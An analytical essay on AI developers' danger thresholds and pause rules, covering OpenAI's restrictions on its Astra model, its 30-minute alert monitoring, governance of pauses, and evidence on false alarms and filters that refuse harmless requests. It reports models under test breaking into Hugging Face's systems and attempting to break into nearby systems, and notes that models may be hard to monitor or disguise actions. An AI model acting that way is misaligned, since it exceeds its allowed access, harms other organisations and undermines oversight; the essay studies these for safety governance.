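Under the "cannot rule out" standard, a company adds safeguards to a model unless staff can show that it is not dangerous. The alternative is to add them only after staff have shown that the model is dangerous. The two rules lead to different decisions only when the evidence is inconclusive. An invented set of 1,000 assessments shows how much the choice of rule can matter.

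| Test result | Dangerous models | Harmless models |
|---|---|---|
| Rules out danger | 2 | 700 |
| Inconclusive | 18 | 240 |
| Shows danger | 30 | 10 |

If the company acts only when a test shows danger, it misses 20 dangerous models and raises 10 false alarms. Under the "cannot rule out" standard, it misses 2 and raises 250 false alarms. The stricter rule avoids 18 misses but adds 240 false alarms, so it is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 13 times as bad as a false alarm. Most people would probably accept that a miss is that much worse when the danger is a biological weapon.

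The standard also gives the company a reason to pay for better tests. A vague test rarely proves anything, so it saves the company money if staff must prove danger before adding safeguards. The same test leads to expensive safeguards if staff must rule danger out. Putting the burden of proof on the company is also reasonable because it has the best access to the model.

A company has to decide how much doubt it will tolerate, since no test removes all of it. Sonnet 4 scored 55 and 64 percent on the two long virology tasks, both in the zone where Anthropic called for further evaluation. After considering the model's other results, Anthropic still judged it below the threshold and released it with the ordinary protections. That may have been the right decision, but it shows that "cannot rule out" depends on judgment as much as "meaningful assistance" does. Under its policy, Anthropic had to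 assess whether a model was "unlikely" to reach a threshold, but the policy didn't define "unlikely" as a probability.

### When every new model sets off the alarm

Suppose the test in the example saturates and can no longer clear any model. The 702 models that it used to clear now get inconclusive results, so the company puts safeguards on all 1,000, and 950 of these are false alarms. A critic could fairly object that the threshold no longer distinguishes one model from another, and that the public cannot tell whether a company has found something alarming or has run out of useful tests. A reader commenting on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was unsure how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic treated as if it had.

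The same safeguards applied either way, so users saw no difference. But the distinction affects what people may infer from the safeguards and whether the company may later remove them. Google DeepMind makes the distinction clearer by giving such models a separate label, "cannot rule out being at the CCL" (Critical Capability Level). In a footnote to its 2025 policy, Anthropic had warned of a possibly long period in which it could not show that models were close to a threshold but still could not rule out the risk.

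The reply to the critic is that safeguards are meant to prevent harm, so a company has to decide whether to apply them even when it does not know whether a model is dangerous. Ho and Berg take roughly this view. They did not think the published tests gave strong evidence that AI could help amateurs build biological weapons. But they considered Anthropic "largely justified" in activating ASL-3, because the tests made the danger plausible and could not settle whether it was real.

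The strength of this reply depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. With the saturated test, the "cannot rule out" standard prevents 20 misses that the laxer rule would allow, but adds 940 false alarms. It is therefore worthwhile only if a miss is more than 47 times as bad as a false alarm, up from 13 times when the test worked. Not knowing whether a model is dangerous thus justifies a filter that blocks a narrow range of questions about dangerous viruses much more easily than it justifies withholding the model from everyone. The case for safeguards is also stronger when a larger share of models is dangerous.

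Saturation has since made it harder to decide on other grounds as well. Anthropic said in 2026 that ruling out its AI research threshold for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 took assessments "more subjective than we would like". *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, posted on LessWrong, found that the company's judgment of the newer model's chemical and biological risks also relied largely on subjective evidence. It called for outsiders to check the main claims or make their own assessment, with access to the unpublished data.

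Harder tests would make the threshold informative again. Ho and Berg suggest running laboratory trials with volunteers perhaps every six months, since a trial for every release may cost too much. These trials could overstate the danger by giving volunteers an equipped laboratory that a real attacker would have to obtain in secret, or understate it because volunteers have less time and determination. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind considered early results from an independent laboratory trial, but the volunteers had used models from the previous generation. If trials take longer than the gap between releases, the company has to decide on each new model before the results for it arrive.

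## What happens when a threshold is crossed

Once staff conclude that a model has crossed a threshold, or that they cannot rule it out, someone has to halt some of the work. By then the company is often preparing a launch, and the people who want to continue may have good arguments, so it is much easier to agree on the rules beforehand.

Suppose a company adopts this rule for models that are getting better at hacking. When a model breaks into half of the simulated networks without human help, the head of security testing declares the same day that the threshold has been crossed. All work that gives the model internet access stops within 24 hours. Only the chief executive and the chair of the board's safety committee, acting together, can override the stop, and they must give their reasons in writing. The company publishes the declaration within a week. Work resumes once outside testers have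 tried for two weeks to break out of the new test environment and failed.

The rule for a crossed threshold settles who declares the crossing, what stops by default, how soon it stops, who may override the stop, what the company publishes and what evidence lifts the restriction. The default matters most in the first few days, when the facts are unclear. If work continues until everyone agrees, people can keep working by prolonging the argument. The evidence for lifting the restriction is easy to neglect because it seems less urgent, but if nobody describes it in advance, the restriction may end because people are tired of it or continue long after the problem is fixed.

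### OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply its Preparedness Framework to Astra, a model it was about to release. Under the framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a broad goal. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about, and a hardened system has extra protection against attack. If a model reaches the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

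On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the next day. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limits on network access. Work that met them could continue, with automated monitoring wherever Astra used tools and took actions on its own. OpenAI also voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

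On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) made the requirements more specific. Any work that ran code written by a model now needed stronger isolation. OpenAI redesigned its networks so that a break-in at one point would not by itself give access to the internet or other internal systems. It also began using its own models to test these barriers with simulated attacks. A significant number of Astra projects were still waiting to move to the new environments, and OpenAI gave priority to safety research. The largest planned training run was also on hold.

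OpenAI restarted that large run on 28 August, after the new requirements were in place, but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also set out the release plan, under which most users would get Astra with its advanced hacking abilities restricted and a small group of testers would get fuller access for defensive work. According to Forlini's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (2026), the group included the US government and organisations responsible for critical infrastructure. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September.

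### Two pauses with different causes

Separately from the restrictions on Astra, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks that summer. The pause followed an incident in July in which OpenAI models under test, not including Astra, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

| | Two-week training pause | Restrictions on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The Hugging Face incident | Test results suggesting that Astra might be at the Critical level |
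| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training | Internal work with Astra that did not meet the new security requirements |
| How work resumed | At a smaller scale after two weeks, with the largest runs held back for longer | Project by project, as each met the requirements |

(Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which a model gets rewards for good results.)

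OpenAI's own account blurred the difference at first. Its 18 August post opened with both the incident and Astra's test results, then described a general slowdown that included the two-week pause. Its 1 September post was clearer, describing the pause as following the incident and giving OpenAI time to strengthen the training systems.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns. But no capability threshold triggered the two-week pause, and a company with no framework might have done the same after its models had attacked another firm. Only the restrictions on Astra test whether a threshold chosen in advance can slow a company down before the restricted model has done any harm.

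The slowdown was set for a fixed period, which is easy to announce and check, but the problem may take longer to fix. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the slowdown and argued that a developer should take as long as it needs to meet a safety standard, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The Astra restrictions come closer to that, since each project had to meet the requirements before it could resume.

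### How strong was the evidence?

Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected the model had learned about some of the flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. On that test, Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

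OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes more direct evidence from trials on real software. Experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard research tools, then supervised it for safety but offered no ideas. After 29 hours it could run its own commands outside a browser's protections. That version of the browser turned out to lack some of its usual defences, but Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

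Outside testing produced more mixed results. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. At the second-highest of four difficulty levels, Astra's success rate was 39 percent and Sol's was 17 percent, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. But neither model solved any of the seven challenges at the highest level, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

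It is therefore debatable whether Astra strictly met the first condition. OpenAI's experts published results for two hardened targets, which hardly counts as "many", and the framework does not define "hardened". Irregular succeeded against more kinds of system, but weaker ones. Still, the two results on hardened targets came within days of work and without human guidance, so it is hard to argue that the model was clearly below the threshold. That was enough for the restrictions of 7 August, which required only that OpenAI could not rule the danger out.

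In December, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) provided stronger support. Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated network, has stronger security than its earlier one, and its designers planted no way in. Both Astra models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never managed it. The result bears mainly on the second condition, attacking a well-protected target from start to finish. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards and nobody was defending the network, so the test measured the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary user could get them to do.

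### Did OpenAI do what its framework required?

| Part of the trigger | Preparedness Framework | What happened with Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Who declares the crossing | The Safety Advisory Group assesses the model, and leadership makes the final decision | OpenAI announced the conclusion as a company |
| What stops by default | Further development, until safeguards for the Critical level exist | Work that did not meet the new requirements |
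| Deadline | None | OpenAI announced its first steps within a day |
| Who may override | Leadership, with the board able to reverse its decision | OpenAI reported no override |
| What the company publishes | Test results and reasoning for major releases | Three posts before the release, then the system card |
| What lifts the restriction | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | New security requirements for internal work, and an internal safeguards report for the release |

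The clearest difference is that only part of Astra's development stopped. Read strictly, "halt further development" means that all of it should have stopped until OpenAI had written down a standard for the Critical level. The 2025 text contains detailed safeguards only for the lower level, High. OpenAI was still defining stronger ones in the weeks after 7 August, while some of Astra's training and evaluation continued.

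OpenAI has a reasonable defence. On 7 August it had not yet found that Astra was at the Critical level, so the strict rule arguably did not apply. For models that the company expects to reach that level, another passage of the framework calls for additional safeguards during development, which is compatible with continuing under tighter control. The Safety Advisory Group is also supposed to recommend measures that are as targeted as possible. Some of the paused work was safety research, which a complete halt would have delayed.

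This defence makes the order of events look odd, though. OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August and confirmed the Critical level four days later, as the restrictions were easing. The framework allows this if OpenAI had met the new standard by then. Outsiders could not check whether it had, because the framework contained no Critical standard to compare with the safeguards. The ambiguity could also matter under California's Senate Bill 53, which makes such frameworks binding.

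There is a stronger case that OpenAI acted late. In 2025 it said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level before the update. OpenAI had released its first model at the High level for cybersecurity in February 2026. The High level could have served as an early warning, but about six months later the company was still working out what the Critical level required.

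OpenAI's monitoring was also late. Before the summer, it focused on the work the company considered riskiest and did not cover every training run or test in which models used tools. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told Forlini that keeping close track of what agents do is "101 of agent monitoring". In OpenAI's favour, it acted on Astra within days of the first worrying results, without waiting to confirm them, which would have taken most of August.

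The release decision depended on evidence about the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of disguised hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Further layers of protection would have to catch the requests Astra didn't refuse. In simulations based on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into nearby systems in 56 percent of tests when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did. However, OpenAI also disclosed that Astra's behaviour was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

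The company did not say in advance what refusal rate would have been too low, or how much harder to monitor a model could be before the company had to withhold it. Its Safety Advisory Group saw a fuller report than the public did. Readers can therefore see that the safeguards improved, but cannot tell whether they met a required minimum.

### A trigger that runs on a 30-minute clock

The new monitoring system has a much smaller trigger, which OpenAI specified more precisely. Simple detectors check a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to slower, more powerful automated systems, which check the model's actions and written reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or other serious misbehaviour. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting the activity.

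If the system detects that a model has probably broken through a critical security barrier, it sends a highest-priority alert to the safety, security and research teams. The teams have 30 minutes to prove that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This default means stopping when in doubt. In a hypothetical set of 100 top-priority alerts, 10 are real and 90 are false. Within half an hour, staff confirm 6 of the real ones and clear 60 of the false ones, but they are still unsure about the other 34.

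| Rule | Needless pauses | Real breaches still running after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Pause at once on every alert | 90 | 0 |
| Pause unless staff show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | 30 | 0 |
| Pause only if staff show that the alert is real | 0 | 4 |

OpenAI's rule prevents 4 more misses than the last rule but causes 30 more needless pauses, so it is worthwhile if a miss is more than 7.5 times as bad as a needless pause. That condition seems easy to meet, because staff can restart a training run within hours, whereas stolen data or a break-in at another company may be impossible to undo. Pausing at once would stop the real breaches up to half an hour sooner, but it would triple the number of needless pauses.

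With a longer deadline of two hours, staff might clear 80 of the false alerts and reduce the needless pauses to 10, but a real breach that they could not confirm would continue for up to two hours. Even under the present rule, a model could keep running for an hour after the system first detected a problem, because the two half-hours add up.

The rule as worded could still fail. Staff are "expected" to pause the activity, but nothing pauses it automatically, and the people alerted include researchers who want their experiment to continue. The word "conclusively" sets a strict standard for clearing an alert, but only if somebody later checks the decisions. A simple safeguard would be to record who cleared each alert and why, and have people outside the project review a sample of these decisions.

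OpenAI estimates that the monitoring requires additional compute equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference compute it covers. Inference means running a model to produce output, which happens in testing, ordinary use and reinforcement learning, when a model makes many attempts at each task. The figure varies a lot between types of work and applies only to monitored inference. If a company monitored 30 percent of its inference, the monitoring would require about 6 percent of its total inference compute. The Next Web notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the share it monitors and does not plan to charge customers for this internal monitoring.

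A developer pays for monitoring even if no alarm ever goes off. Needless pauses and delayed research are further losses. A developer under financial pressure could save money by monitoring less, which would also produce fewer alerts and might look like an improvement in safety. If developers published the share of work they monitor alongside the number of alerts, a reduction in monitoring would be harder to hide.

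### Who can stop the work, and who can restart it

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone they choose makes the final decision. Leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can decide without them. The framework states that the group cannot "filibuster", or hold up a decision by refusing to finish its work. In an emergency, the group can review a report urgently while its chair coordinates an immediate response with leadership. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information and review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

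Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversaw the policy. Before going ahead with a model, they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic and elects some of the board's members. Advance notice is most useful for steps that are hard to undo. OpenAI's framework gives its board a clearer power to reverse a decision, but the board might use it only after a model is already on the market.

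The companies now differ more in what they have promised to stop. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause training models whose abilities outgrew its control over them. It argued, in a statement quoted by Axios, that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe". Days before OpenAI described its slowdown on 18 August, Anthropic argued in a risk report that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as its safeguards held.

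Either policy can be sound if it rests on good judgment. A promise to stop means that whoever wants to continue must justify it, while Anthropic's current approach depends on the company assessing its own safeguards correctly. In both companies, the people who make the final decision are also responsible for commercial results. That is hard to avoid, because somebody has to weigh the danger against the company's other goals, and a safety committee with an absolute veto might never approve anything risky.

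Developers could limit the conflict by making it easier to stop a project than to restart it. Several people could each have the power to pause a project for a few days, while resuming it would take the agreement of at least two, one of whom does not manage the product. This would cause more needless pauses, but they would be short. OpenAI's 30-minute rule already works somewhat like this for individual experiments, but under its rules for whole models, the same leadership decides both whether to stop and whether to resume.

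Nobody outside OpenAI had a formal part in the Astra decision. The US government learned of the delay because the company chose to report it, and Axios reported that an official process for evaluating models before release was still unfinished. OpenAI's framework calls for publishing the results at launch, so the company could have said nothing until then.

### Exchanging plans before a crisis

Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise was what other companies would do. A developer that knew its rivals would stop at the same point would have less to lose by stopping. But most frameworks cover only the developer's own conduct, and rivals have to guess how the developer would apply its framework under pressure.

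*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes that AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies exchange their if-then response plans in advance, because each controls part of the response. They would disclose their triggers and how they would get from a signal to a decision.

A public authority would keep these plans in a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel with changing membership would choose the scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's systems but gets no further. Each organisation would file the threshold at which it would act, the action it would take and the resources it had set aside. The authority would compare the plans, look for gaps and conflicts, and revise the scenarios after drills and real incidents. It could make the scenarios widely available and restrict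 access to the plans.

Suppose two AI developers each plan to move dangerous work into isolated data centres if their models reach a critical level of hacking ability. Both rent from the same cloud provider, which has enough isolated capacity for only one. Each plan looks sound on its own, and the developers would discover the conflict only when both needed the space. If they had filed their plans, the provider could have added capacity or agreed with them on who would go first.

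Mengesha draws on fields that have had longer to work out how to respond when a threshold is crossed. International health rules require countries to report certain outbreaks within a set time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for classifying nuclear incidents, so officials do not have to agree on terms during an emergency. In experiments where players must jointly contribute enough to avoid a disaster, cooperation tends to collapse when they do not know how much is enough, even among people who want it to succeed. Mengesha argues that AI developers are in a similar position, since they disagree about where the danger begins and cannot tell how the others would respond.

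Knowing the other plans would remove only the second of those uncertainties. A registry cannot establish how capable a model must be to cause a disaster, and a plan is of little use if its author would abandon it under pressure. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation or access to public computing resources. Organisations could also post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. But somebody would first have to decide whether the trigger had been met, which could take a long time, judging by the dispute over "many" and "hardened".

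Companies also have reasons to stay vague. A precise plan limits what managers can do later and weakens their position in negotiations with regulators and competitors. Mengesha acknowledges this, but thinks disclosure without legal obligations might still improve coordination considerably. That is plausible for practical matters such as whom to call or how much secure capacity to reserve, where everyone gains from knowing. Disclosure is less likely to persuade a company to hold back a profitable model while a rival goes ahead. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called for tools to coordinate the pace of development across companies and countries. Those tools would have to include a way to check that the others had slowed down.

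## False alarms and what they do to credibility

OpenAI released Astra about four weeks after it first restricted work on the model. If there had been no danger, customers would have lost up to four weeks of use and OpenAI up to four weeks of sales. A false alarm also takes safety staff away from other work and may reduce the public's trust in the company. Worst of all, people may ignore the next alarm. But people who have lost some trust may still heed a warning, just as a driver who thinks the weather service exaggerates may still stay home when it warns of ice.

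Psychologists call the idea that false alarms teach people to ignore warnings the "cry wolf" effect. Believing in the effect can itself do harm. According to *'Deaf Ears'* (Mackie, 2016), emergency agencies may be tempted to delay warnings or play them down because they worry that the public will tire of them. An AI company that thought this way might wait for near-certainty before raising an alarm, so it matters how strong the effect is.

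### The effect in the laboratory

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz collected the classic experiments on false alarms in *Cry Wolf* (1984). Volunteers waited for an electric shock, and Breznitz studied how a false alarm changed their fear when the threat returned. In some experiments they could also protect themselves during a three-minute period with three successive warnings, and most who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. False alarms affected both fear and protective behaviour, and Breznitz limited the time for deciding in a further experiment to try to separate the two.

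Fearing a shock is very different from making a decision about money or public safety. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, came closer to studying such decisions with a game in which players ran a road maintenance company. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, describes the design in detail. Each night for 60 nights, players chose whether to spend $1,000 on salting the roads or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. Salting was therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20 percent.

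A computer advised most players, and the chance of frost at which it recommended salt differed between groups. Frost came on 18 of the 60 nights. The analysis covered 354 students, including a group that received no advice.

| Chance of frost at which the computer advised salt | False alarms | Frosts missed | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance (1.00 means the advice had no effect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
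| 10% | 38 | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 29 | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 18 | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 8 | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Trust rose as false alarms fell, which is the cry wolf effect. But the group with the fewest false alarms ignored the advice, perhaps because the advice had missed most of the frosts. A company that raised its threshold to protect its reputation might therefore find that people trusted its warnings more but followed them less.

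Among players who saw only the advice, raising the threshold from 20 to 30 percent removed 11 false alarms but did not significantly change trust, compliance or decision quality. More than half the alarms were false even in the best group, so the experiment cannot show how people would treat a system that was nearly always right.

### Tornado warnings and the people who hear them

About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, and the share varies from place to place. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used this variation to test for a cry wolf effect in casualties from 1986 to 2004. Where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths from a tornado were between 12 and 29 percent higher and expected injuries between 14 and 32 percent higher, other things being equal. Shorter notice increased casualties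 by about as much as false alarms did. Simmons and Sutter concluded that the weather service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to avoid false alarms.

This is serious evidence, but it does not show whether the victims heard a warning and ignored it. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed households within a month of each warning and asked what they had done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action. But a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict how common people there thought false alarms were. If residents had not noticed the difference, it is harder to see how the false alarms could have taught them to ignore warnings. Some other feature of those counties may explain part of the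 result.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, ran four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and did not find that false alarms made people less likely to respond to tornado warnings. The share of warnings that were false alarms in a respondent's county did not predict whether they had taken protective action. That share averaged almost 90 percent, but people guessed about 39 percent. Those who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted, possibly because people who follow the weather closely notice more warnings and more false alarms.

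Neither survey is conclusive, because both relied on people's memories of what they did. Lim and colleagues also had less variation in false alarm rates to compare, because about 30 percent of their respondents lived in counties where every recent warning had been false. The casualty figures are reason to take the effect seriously, but the surveys suggest that the public is far more forgiving than the fable implies. Players in the salting game saw the result of every alarm and paid for every needless precaution, whereas most people under a tornado warning never learn exactly what happened, and sheltering for half an hour is a small inconvenience.

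### Alarm fatigue in a children's hospital

Nurses, by contrast, may hear hundreds of alarms in a shift. For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours, during which the monitors produced 5,070 alarms. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 87 percent in intensive care and 99 percent on the general ward needed no action. The team then measured how quickly nurses outside the patient's room responded to alarms that might have been critical.

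| Needless alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours | Estimated response time in intensive care | Estimated response time on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

Response times roughly doubled on the ward and tripled in intensive care. Fatigue would explain this, but so might workload, since a nurse whose patients set off many alarms may also be busier. The study was too small to take workload into account.

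A larger study by the same group makes simple fatigue look like a less likely explanation. *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and Holmes, 2017) again found that fewer than 1 percent of alarms called for action. But according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, nurses answered those few in under a minute on average. They seem to have learned which alarms would matter and let the others wait. This is a sensible way to handle a bad alarm system, but it depends on the nurses guessing right.

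### What carries over to AI

The hospital evidence applies best to staff who monitor AI systems in operation. OpenAI's monitoring team, which has 30 minutes to clear a top-priority alert, may also face many false alarms. But nurses know their patients and have seen real emergencies, while monitoring staff may go months without seeing a real breach and so have little chance to learn what one looks like. A misbehaving model, unlike a failing heart, might also disguise its actions.

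The tornado surveys are a better guide to how the general public reacts, because the public rarely finds out whether an alarm about an AI model was justified. However, people are supposed to take shelter when they hear a tornado siren, whereas they usually don't have to do anything when a company announces that a model is dangerous. The company instead risks losing their support for future precautions, which none of these studies measured.

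Like the players in the salting game, executives and legislators pay for precautions and look for results. But the players get 60 rounds, with a clear answer the next morning. Executives and legislators may see a handful of alarms a year and argue about each for much longer, so one memorable case could influence them more than any false-alarm rate.

### GPT-2

For AI, that case is probably GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fluent text, which was new at the time. OpenAI published a small version but withheld the full one, saying it feared people would use it to write misleading news stories, impersonate others and automate spam. It called the decision an experiment and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model.

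News stories soon described an AI too dangerous to release. Some researchers welcomed the attempt to consider misuse before publication, but others were angry. Anima Anandkumar, who worked at Caltech and the chipmaker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping its work, spreading fear and making the results harder to reproduce.

OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, then the full model in November, and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its tests had given the concern some support, because readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility on average. But they rated text from the August version, which was half the size, 6.72, so holding back the full model added little protection.

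Withholding the full GPT-2 model might still have prevented some misuse. But two graduate students at Brown University had published their own model of the same size in August, after training it with roughly $50,000 worth of cloud computing. For more than two months, anyone who wanted a model like GPT-2 could have used theirs. No obvious harm occurred in that period, which suggests that the full model was not very dangerous, although a well-run propaganda campaign might be hard to notice in two months.

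The alarm was probably false about GPT-2 itself, but it was partly right as a forecast about language models. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence campaigns that used its later models, but it did not think these models had helped the campaigns reach many more people.

Outsiders had to wait nine months to study the largest version of GPT-2. The damage to credibility is harder to estimate. The episode gave critics an example to cite whenever a company described a new model as dangerous, and it probably did more damage because far more people remembered "too dangerous to release" than remembered that OpenAI had called its decision an experiment.

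### Filters that stop harmless work

Most false alarms in AI now occur when a safeguard blocks a legitimate request, and they attract no headlines. An early version of Anthropic's classifiers, filters it later used to protect Claude Opus 4, resisted attacks well but refused too many harmless questions to be practical. The improved version that Anthropic described in early 2025 cut the success rate of a large set of automated jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. It increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and required about 24 percent more computation.

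In January 2026 Anthropic reported that a redesigned system refused 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic and added about 1 percent to the computation. Some of the refused requests may have been harmful, so the rate of false refusals could be even lower. The improvement came from a better filter, without letting more attacks succeed.

Even when the average is this low, refusals can be a serious problem for a few people. Suppose scientists who work on dangerous viruses send 1 in 1,000 requests and receive all the refusals. An overall refusal rate of 0.05 percent would then mean that the filter refused half of their requests. Exemptions for vetted organisations, which Anthropic offers, are therefore more useful than they seem from the average alone.

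False refusals are more likely to interrupt long tasks. If an AI agent makes 1,000 requests during a project, and each has a 0.05 percent chance of a false refusal, the chance of at least one interruption is about 39 percent. At the older rate of 0.38 percent, it would be about 98 percent. This calculation treats the refusals as independent, but in practice they would cluster, leaving many projects untouched and making others almost impossible to finish.

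Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned users that its safety checks might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and work with no apparent connection to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, a user might be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task running through OpenAI's programming interface would stop. OpenAI's warning did not include an estimate of how often this would happen, but the company said the safeguards would cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended and that it would keep adjusting them.

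Some of the people who lose access are trying to prevent the same harm. OpenAI acknowledged that its limits would keep some agencies and businesses from repairing weaknesses in their systems (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*). Customers can also switch to a competitor with weaker safeguards. LeClerc describes earlier research in which frequent false alarms led people to stop using a warning system. If the same happens with AI filters, a company that blocks too much may make its own model safer while driving both defenders and attackers to competitors.

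### Alarms that only look false

Experts disagree about what counts as a false alarm. The US weather service counts a tornado warning as false if the tornado touches down outside the warned area or time period, or if nobody can confirm that there was one. Some residents in the survey by Trainor and colleagues called such events near misses, and a family that watched a tornado pass a mile away is unlikely to consider the warning a false alarm.

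Bonafide and colleagues avoided the terms "true" and "false" for a related reason. In intensive care, 76 percent of the alarms about patients' conditions were valid, meaning the monitor had measured the patient correctly, but only 13 percent required action. A child's heart rate could be outside the set limits without putting the child in danger.

The same distinction applies to AI thresholds. When OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level, it made a claim about what the model could do. Astra later broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, which supported that claim whether or not any criminal had tried to use the model for an attack. The absence of a disaster does not show that the measurement was wrong. Critics may still be right that the danger was too small to justify the response, but that is a separate argument about the risk.

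A warning can also look worse than it was because it came early. OpenAI raised concerns about automated propaganda in 2019 and was reporting actual campaigns five years later. A company should not get unlimited credit for early warnings, because almost any warning about AI might come true eventually. A company that expects a danger within a year should say so, and accept that it was wrong about the timing if the danger does not appear by then.

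An alarm is hardest to judge when no attack followed and the precaution may be why. The best evidence comes from cases where the precaution was missing. The Brown University copy of GPT-2 provided some of this evidence, and a rival's unprotected model could provide more today. A company can also check whether people blocked by its filters sought the same help elsewhere.

One quiet year is little evidence for or against a warning of a fairly unlikely event. If a company estimates a 20 percent chance of a serious attack, it should expect no attack four times out of five. Over ten separate warnings of this kind, the chance of seeing no attack would be about 11 percent if the estimates were right and nothing had been done to reduce the danger. Critics would have reasonable grounds to suspect the company of exaggerating only after ten such warnings had passed without an attack.

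All of these explanations are legitimate, but a company that could choose between them afterwards would never have to admit a mistake. It needs to write down beforehand what it expects to find and what result would make it conclude that the alarm was false.

### Are danger announcements a form of marketing?

Critics have good reason to be suspicious. Customers who hear that a model is dangerously capable also learn that it is very capable, and limiting access can make them want it more. OpenAI's announcement that Astra had reached the Critical level also included the model's test scores and its lead over its predecessor, which are relevant to the danger but could also be used to sell the model.

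Alarms may also bring regulation that favors large companies. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear-mongering to pursue "regulatory capture", the use of rules to serve the industry or company they are supposed to restrain. Established developers can afford lawyers, testers and secure data centers that a new company might not be able to, so a rule that sounds neutral may keep out competitors.

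The charge is more plausible for some rules than others. Anthropic supported California's Senate Bill 53, which exempts small companies from its duty to publish a safety framework. That duty therefore seems unlikely to crush a small rival. A requirement that every developer obtain an expensive licence before training a model would deserve much more suspicion.

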